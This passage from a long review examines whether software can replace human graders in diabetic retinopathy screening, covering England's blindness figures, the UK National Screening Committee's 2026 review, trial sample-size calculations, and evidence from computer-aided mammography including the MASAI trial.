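In overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, the disease is real, and a panel of experts with perfect images would agree with the diagnosis. An 80-year-old with R2 and heart failure may well die before new vessels form, and a younger person's retinopathy may stay stable for decades if their blood sugar improves.

English figures give a rough idea of how many people screening refers for each one it saves from blindness. According to The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an eye on diabetes*, 2.23 million people attended screening in 2017–18, and programmes made 8,782 urgent and 54,893 routine referrals to eye departments. That is 63,675 referrals, or 2.9% of the people screened. Suppose screening prevented 2,000 cases of certified blindness a year, more than the 1,334 England recorded for diabetic eye disease in 2009/10. One referral in 32 would have prevented a case of blindness. Treatment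 also prevents lesser losses of sight, so more people than that benefit, but probably not most of those referred.

Overdiagnosis is probably less of a problem here than in cancer screening. In Protocol W, more than half of the eyes in the sham group developed a complication within four years, so disease at that level is rarely harmless in someone who lives long enough. Overdiagnosis would do more harm if doctors gave injections for every R2 grade, because each injection carries a small risk of a serious infection inside the eye. Software could add to that harm if it detected more mild disease in a service that treated it early.

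### Screening itself and the decline in blindness

A trial that offered screening to only one of two groups, then compared their sight, would test all the links at once. No such trial of retinopathy screening appears to have been published. By the time good cameras were available, the laser trials had shown that treatment worked, and leaving people undiagnosed would have been hard to justify. Researchers have instead compared ways of screening. Broadbent and colleagues (2021) randomised 4,534 people in Liverpool to yearly appointments or to intervals based on personal risk. In *Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy*, they reported that the risk-based intervals led to over 40% fewer appointments, with similar attendance and no important loss of detection. The trial wasn't designed to detect a difference in blindness.

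The main direct evidence on sight is therefore the fall in blindness after screening began. The Ophthalmologist reports that certifications of blindness from diabetic eye disease in England fell 37%, from 1,334 in 2009/10 to 840 in 2018/19. Their share of all blindness certifications fell from 5.5% to 3.5%.

The number of people with diabetes rose over the same period, so their average risk of going blind must have fallen by more than 37%. An increase in diagnoses of mild diabetes could not explain why fewer people went blind, although it could have lowered the average risk without helping anyone.

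Other changes could explain it, though. English screening began in 2003, so the programme was already running when these figures were recorded. Injections for macular oedema also came into use during those years, and the NHS approved the first of them in 2013. Better control of blood sugar and blood pressure would have helped too, and doctors may have changed how they certified blindness.

The earlier history is better evidence for screening. Laser treatment had been available since the 1970s, yet retinopathy stopped being the leading cause of certified blindness in working-age adults only after national screening began, so late detection had probably been an important part of the problem. It's reasonable to conclude that screening followed by treatment saves sight, although how much of the decline it caused is unknown. But human graders read the English photographs, so this history doesn't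 establish whether software would read them as well.

### The British committee's review

The UK National Screening Committee's external review of March 2026 assessed a proposal to replace the first human grader with software, using the committee's criteria for any screening programme.

| Criterion | Evidence that the reviewers relied on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (criteria 4 and 5) | Seven studies with 25 comparisons between software and human graders | Met for some systems |
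| Effectiveness (criterion 11) | Four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States | Not met |
| Cost-effectiveness (criterion 14) | No British study published since 2020 | Not met |

Three systems in the London study, EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC, matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, including in each age and ethnic group, but had lower specificity. The reviewers found no evidence on vision loss or quality of life. They also found no randomised trial from Britain or a comparable country that tested automated grading as the first of several levels of grading.

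The evidence on cost was out of date. The committee's previous review, in 2021, had found five economic studies of three older systems, published between 2007 and 2017. They generally concluded that software was cheaper than manual grading but less effective. Newer studies exist from Brazil, China and the United States, but the reviewers considered only British ones because costs depend on local wages and prices.

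The reviewers recommend an in-service evaluation, in which some programmes would use an approved system on real patients and collect data. The software could replace the first grader, or it could filter the photographs so that the first grader sees only those it flagged and a sample of those it cleared. Filtering would save less labour, but flagged photographs would go through more human checks, so false alarms would be less likely to reach a hospital. The reviewers want the evaluation to cover the whole pathway, including how later graders respond, costs, and how many people are referred for treatment, but they don't specify vision loss as a measure.

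The reviewers explain elsewhere why a trial might not be practical. Human graders in British programmes miss very little sight-threatening disease, the disease progresses slowly, and vision loss is rare, so a trial might be too small to find a difference. They suggest that comparing the accuracy of software and human graders "might be a reasonable compromise". The effectiveness criterion is unmet because nobody has measured health outcomes, but the reviewers doubt that a trial could measure the most important one, vision loss. The committee will have to decide whether good results from the in-service evaluation would be enough.

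The UK National Screening Committee closed its consultation on the review on 3 August 2026 and said it would consider the responses before updating its recommendation. It appears not to have published a new recommendation by early December, so its existing recommendation against automated grading still stands.

### How many people a trial would need

The reviewers' doubt is easy to check. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group of a trial as

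*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average risk in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because *d* is squared, a difference ten times smaller requires 100 times as many people if the average risk stays the same.

The risks in this table are hypothetical.

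| Comparison | Risk in each group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Screening halves the risk of blindness | 0.20% and 0.10% | 24,000 |
| Software is slightly worse than human graders | 0.10% and 0.11% | 1.7 million |
| The same, for a milder and commoner loss of sight | 1.0% and 1.1% | 166,000 |

A risk of 0.2% is realistic for England. With 840 certifications a year and 2.70 million people offered screening, the yearly risk is about 0.03%, or 0.16% over five years.

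In the first trial in the table, 48 people would be expected to go blind in one group and 24 in the other. That trial would be expensive but possible. The second would need 3.4 million people in total, more than the English programme invites. A trial designed only to show that software is no worse than human graders would need almost as many, with about 1.6 million people in each group to rule out an increase from 0.10% to 0.11%.

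*Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) discusses a more efficient design. Everyone has both tests, and only people whose results disagree are randomised to decide which result their doctors act on. People whose results agree would receive the same care either way, so tracking their outcomes adds no information about the difference between the tests.

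If software and human graders disagreed about 5% of patients, a difference of 0.01 percentage points across all patients would be a difference of 0.2 points among those 5%. If their average risk were 0.5%, the trial would need about 20,000 of them in each group. Researchers would have to screen 800,000 people to find them, but would follow only 40,000. However, half of those 40,000 would be sent home even though one of the two readers had reported referable disease. Given Protocol V, that might be acceptable for mild maculopathy with good vision, but not for suspected new vessels.

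### Relying on accuracy or waiting for outcomes

The case for relying on accuracy is strongest when software replaces one reader in an established programme. If it picks out the same photographs as a human grader, the same people go to the same clinics for treatments that trials have already tested. Any remaining effect on sight is too small for a realistic trial to measure. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* adds that the technology has often changed by the time a trial of a test ends, so the result may apply to a product that is no longer sold. Retinopathy screening itself was introduced on linked evidence and never had a sight trial, so it would be odd to demand one for a single component.

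For this argument to hold, accuracy has to be compared grade by grade, because two readers with equal sensitivity may find different patients. Software could match a grader's overall sensitivity by finding more mild maculopathy while missing more proliferative disease, which would be worse for patients. The comparison also has to cover the final decision as well as the first reading, because human graders may behave differently when software chooses what they see. Even a careful comparison may give the wrong answer if the reference standard favours the first human grader, as it did in London.

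People who want evidence on patient outcomes can point out that plausible reasoning sometimes fails. In Protocol W, for example, injections produced no gain in vision after four years, even though they prevented many complications known to threaten sight. Anyone reasoning from the complications alone would have expected better vision. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, warn that patients and governments take the benefits of tests for granted, although researchers rarely check those benefits in randomised trials.

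No affordable trial will show whether replacing a human grader with software changes the number of people who go blind in England. Requiring such a trial would mean never adopting the software, which would be a problem if the number of photographs grows and leaves too few graders to read them promptly.

Their demand is much more reasonable where software would bring screening to people who have none. Suppose 2% of people in such a region would suffer severe visual loss over several years, 36% of those who need treatment would attend, as in Tanzania, and treatment would work as well as laser did in the DRS. The risk would fall by about a fifth, to 1.6%, and a trial would need about 18,000 people in each group. A government that can't open every site at once could choose the order by lottery and compare people's sight in the early and late districts, without adding to the delay that some districts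 would face anyway.

England could also randomise the order in which local programmes adopt the software. The comparison would be too small to detect a slight change in blindness, but it could measure an outcome more closely tied to sight than accuracy is, such as how many people arrive at hospital with advanced proliferative disease within two years of an all-clear.

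## Outcome evidence from computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are breast X-rays, for a radiologist to consider. American clinics adopted it based on evidence about its accuracy, and large studies of its effects in everyday use came years later. A randomised trial in Sweden has since tested a newer machine-learning system and also counted the cancers that appeared after screening.

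### Approval and payment

Hardin (1999), in *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, describes the first commercial system, ImageChecker. A laser scanner digitized each film. The program then put a triangle over any cluster of three or more bright specks, which could be calcium deposits, and an asterisk over larger pale masses that met its criteria. Radiologists were supposed to read the film first and then check the marks for anything they had missed.

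ImageChecker won US approval in June 1998. The FDA (1998) announced that ImageChecker had raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88 in the manufacturer's studies.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) presents an early case for using such software. The study reviewed the previous mammograms of 427 women whose cancer had been found at screening. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of these earlier films had warranted further tests, and the software marked 89 of the 115. On these figures, radiologists had a sensitivity of 79%, and acting on all 89 marks would have raised it to 95%.

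That gain depends on radiologists picking out the right marks and acting on them. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, was 8.3% before clinics installed the software and 7.6% afterwards. This looked reassuring, but one would also expect it if radiologists ignored most of the marks.

In 2000, Congress required Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to cover CAD. According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, manufacturers had lobbied for this, and Congress had closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. A year after the Medicare decision, the Institute of Medicine recommended that approval and coverage of new screening technologies should depend on improved clinical outcomes, as CancerNetwork reported. The current American rule for such software, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER*, still requires only better reader performance.

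Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) spread quickly once insurers paid for it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. They put its cost at over $400 million a year.

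### What happened in everyday use

In April 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women screened at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted ImageChecker during the study. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, summarised the results and collected reactions. The table compares the seven clinics' results before and after they adopted ImageChecker.

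| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| of which invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| of which ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were too large to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could easily have been a chance result because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, made up a larger share of the cancers found with CAD than of those found without it.

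Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, blamed the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues later estimated that CAD would find about one extra cancer in every 1,000 women if it raised sensitivity by 20%, as its most optimistic supporters believed. Radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find that cancer.

Supporters of CAD objected that the radiologists were still learning to use it. The manufacturer's executives told Diagnostic Imaging that the clinics had used CAD for an average of seven months. Fenton put the average at 18 months, which matches the published data, and said that leaving out the first three months made little difference. The executives also called the comparison lopsided because women at clinics without CAD were older and had denser breasts, and their radiologists were more experienced. These differences weaken comparisons between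 clinics, but they affect the comparison in the table much less, because patients and radiologists at the seven clinics changed little.

Two other objections were stronger. The American College of Radiology (2007) pointed out that the design couldn't show how many of the cancers found with CAD would have been missed without it. Others complained that the study ignored the size and stage of tumours. Fenton and colleagues looked at stage in *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection* (2013), which covered 409,459 mammograms of women in Medicare. CAD was associated with more DCIS and no change in the number of invasive cancers, but the invasive cancers were more often at an early stage (odds ratio 1.27). This is probably the best evidence for CAD, although clinics that bought the software may have differed in other ways. Healthy women also had more biopsies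 at clinics that used CAD.

Lehman and colleagues answered the complaint about inexperience with a larger and later study of 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the findings.

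Lehman and colleagues found that 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it (83.3% compared with 89.6%). The radiologists may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked. In an earlier experiment reported by Patient Care Online, radiologists reading without CAD identified 37.4% of the cancers it had failed to mark, but 30.1% when they could see its output. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about their result because it comes from a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms.

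CAD did better in a randomised British trial that compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported that, among the trial's 31,057 women, the two methods found cancer about equally well. CAD might therefore have replaced a second reader in Europe, where programmes commonly use two, even if it adds little to a single reader's work in America.

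### Labels that arrive later

The American researchers linked mammograms to cancer registries and used recorded diagnoses, rather than a radiologist's opinion, as the reference standard. They counted a clear result as a missed cancer if the woman was diagnosed within a year. Biopsies provide labels for most women with suspicious mammograms, and follow-up provides them for everyone else. The London retinopathy study had no such check on most of the photographs that its initial graders called clear.

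Follow-up labels depend on how long researchers wait for cancers to appear. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that a one-year follow-up limit made CAD look worse than it was. In his example, a clinic finds 800 cancers a year at screening, and another 200 appear within a year of a clear mammogram. With CAD, the clinic finds 100 more that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next round of screening.

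| | Found at screening | Found within a year of a clear result | Measured sensitivity | Sensitivity counting the other 100 as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CAD | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| With CAD | 900 | 200 | 81.8% | 81.8% |

With CAD, the clinic finds 12.5% more cancers, but measured sensitivity rises by less than two percentage points. Without CAD, the 100 women whose cancers it helped find would have had clear mammograms and no diagnosis within the year, so researchers would have counted them as healthy.

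Levman's arithmetic is right, but Fenton's results are still evidence against CAD. Levman recommends comparing the number of cancers found in the first year of use, and Fenton's clinics found almost the same number per 1,000 mammograms after adopting CAD as before. The estimate is imprecise, so a modest increase remains possible. Levman also warns that detection rates become misleading in later years, because software that finds cancers early leaves fewer to find. That is a fair criticism of the equal detection rates in Lehman's study. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are a better measure in that study because earlier detection should make them rarer. Lehman and colleagues found 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without, a difference that could be due to chance but does not suggest a benefit.

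Researchers can also use follow-up to label an old image with information that nobody had when it was taken. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists then judged whether the cancer had been visible and whether the software had marked the right place. Developers can use such cases to test whether software finds cancers that the original readers missed. Labels based on those readers' opinions would record these cancers as healthy tissue.

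Knowing the outcome makes a cancer on an earlier mammogram look easier to find than it was. In Burhenne's study, reviewers looking back could see 67% of the cancers on the previous mammogram, but panels who didn't know the outcome would have recalled only 27% of the women.

The choice of label can change whether a software update looks like an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, the software used in the Swedish trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have seen a clear improvement.

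### The Swedish trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening supported by software. The software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

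The detection figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The specificity and the control group's sensitivity come from epocrates. The totals are simple sums.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
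|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total, per 1,000 women | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the software group. Unlike the first generation of CAD, the software increased detection without increasing false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive result.

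The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with fewer human readings, and they did not. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other, and a simple calculation puts the true effect anywhere from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ecancer announcement *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* said that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. That claim is too strong, because the trial is weak evidence that the new method prevents interval cancers, although it is good evidence that the method is not much worse than double reading.

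The same caution applies to the 27% reduction in more aggressive types of interval cancer that the software's maker has highlighted, because that figure is based on only some of those roughly 175 women.

### Between detection and deaths

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), which reports the trial's final results, defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are closer to a health outcome than detection is, because many are found through symptoms, without an early warning from screening. They also carry a higher risk of death than cancers found at screening (Femtech Insider, *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*). A program can't improve its interval cancer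 rate by finding harmless tumours, because those would rarely have caused symptoms.

Sensitivity doesn't have this protection. Even with the control group's interval cancer rate, the software group's sensitivity would have risen to about 78% because screening found more cancers. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from extra detection alone, whether or not those cancers would have done harm.

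In total, the software group had about 1.2 more diagnosed cancers per 1,000 women than the control group. Some or all of this difference may disappear when later screening finds similar cancers in the control group, and any that remains may be overdiagnosis. The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is more encouraging than the extra DCIS found with the older software, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble could fit the same description.

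Longer follow-up could help to separate the two explanations. If the software only brings diagnoses forward, the number of cancers found in the control group should catch up over later screening rounds. But if the control group also switches to the software, it will find harmless tumours there too, and the gap will close even if many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of deaths prevented, because some women would be cured even with a later diagnosis and others would die despite an earlier one. Better reading also can't prevent all interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms from 119 Swiss interval cancers and could see no sign of cancer in 69% of cases.

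Deaths are also too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference. If the 11 fewer interval cancers were a real effect, and earlier diagnosis saved one in five of those women, the software would have prevented about two deaths among some 53,000 women. The other extra detections might also save lives, but nobody yet knows how many. Ferris Hall, who wrote the editorial published with Fenton's study, called mortality the "gold standard" but expected new technology to overtake any trial that measured it.

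### What carries over to retinopathy

The clearest lesson from CAD is that a program's ability to mark missed disease doesn't show how readers will use its marks. This applies directly to Navarre, where GPs see the software's proposal before they judge a photograph, but less to IDx-DR, which gives a result without a human reader. CAD's failure is therefore poor evidence against autonomous retinal software, whose false alarms reach a patient or a later grader rather than distracting a first reader.

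MASAI's reassuring result doesn't apply to autonomous use either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. Under the English proposal, no grader would look at most of the photographs that the software cleared. A closer retinal equivalent of MASAI would have one human grader check every patient's photographs and use the software to decide which patients need a second grader.

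Payment can also make the evidence harder to collect. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the American research network were digital images read with CAD, which left few unassisted readings for comparison. Retinal programmes could avoid this by randomising the rollout.

The diseases differ in ways that make accuracy a better guide for retinopathy than for breast cancer. Screening found five or six cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI, whereas about 120 per 1,000 London screening visits showed referable retinopathy, so retinal researchers can measure sensitivity with far fewer people. They can also check a negative result within days by taking better photographs or a scan, instead of waiting to see who falls ill. And because retinopathy usually advances slowly, the next screening will often catch a missed case. Follow-up would still be valuable for the most serious errors. The nearest equivalent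 of an interval cancer is proliferative disease that appears between screenings in someone the software had cleared.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that screening by mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, but this overall benefit doesn't show how much a woman gains when software finds a tumour that her radiologist would have missed. The laser trials make it much easier to estimate the gain from finding one more eye with high-risk proliferative retinopathy.
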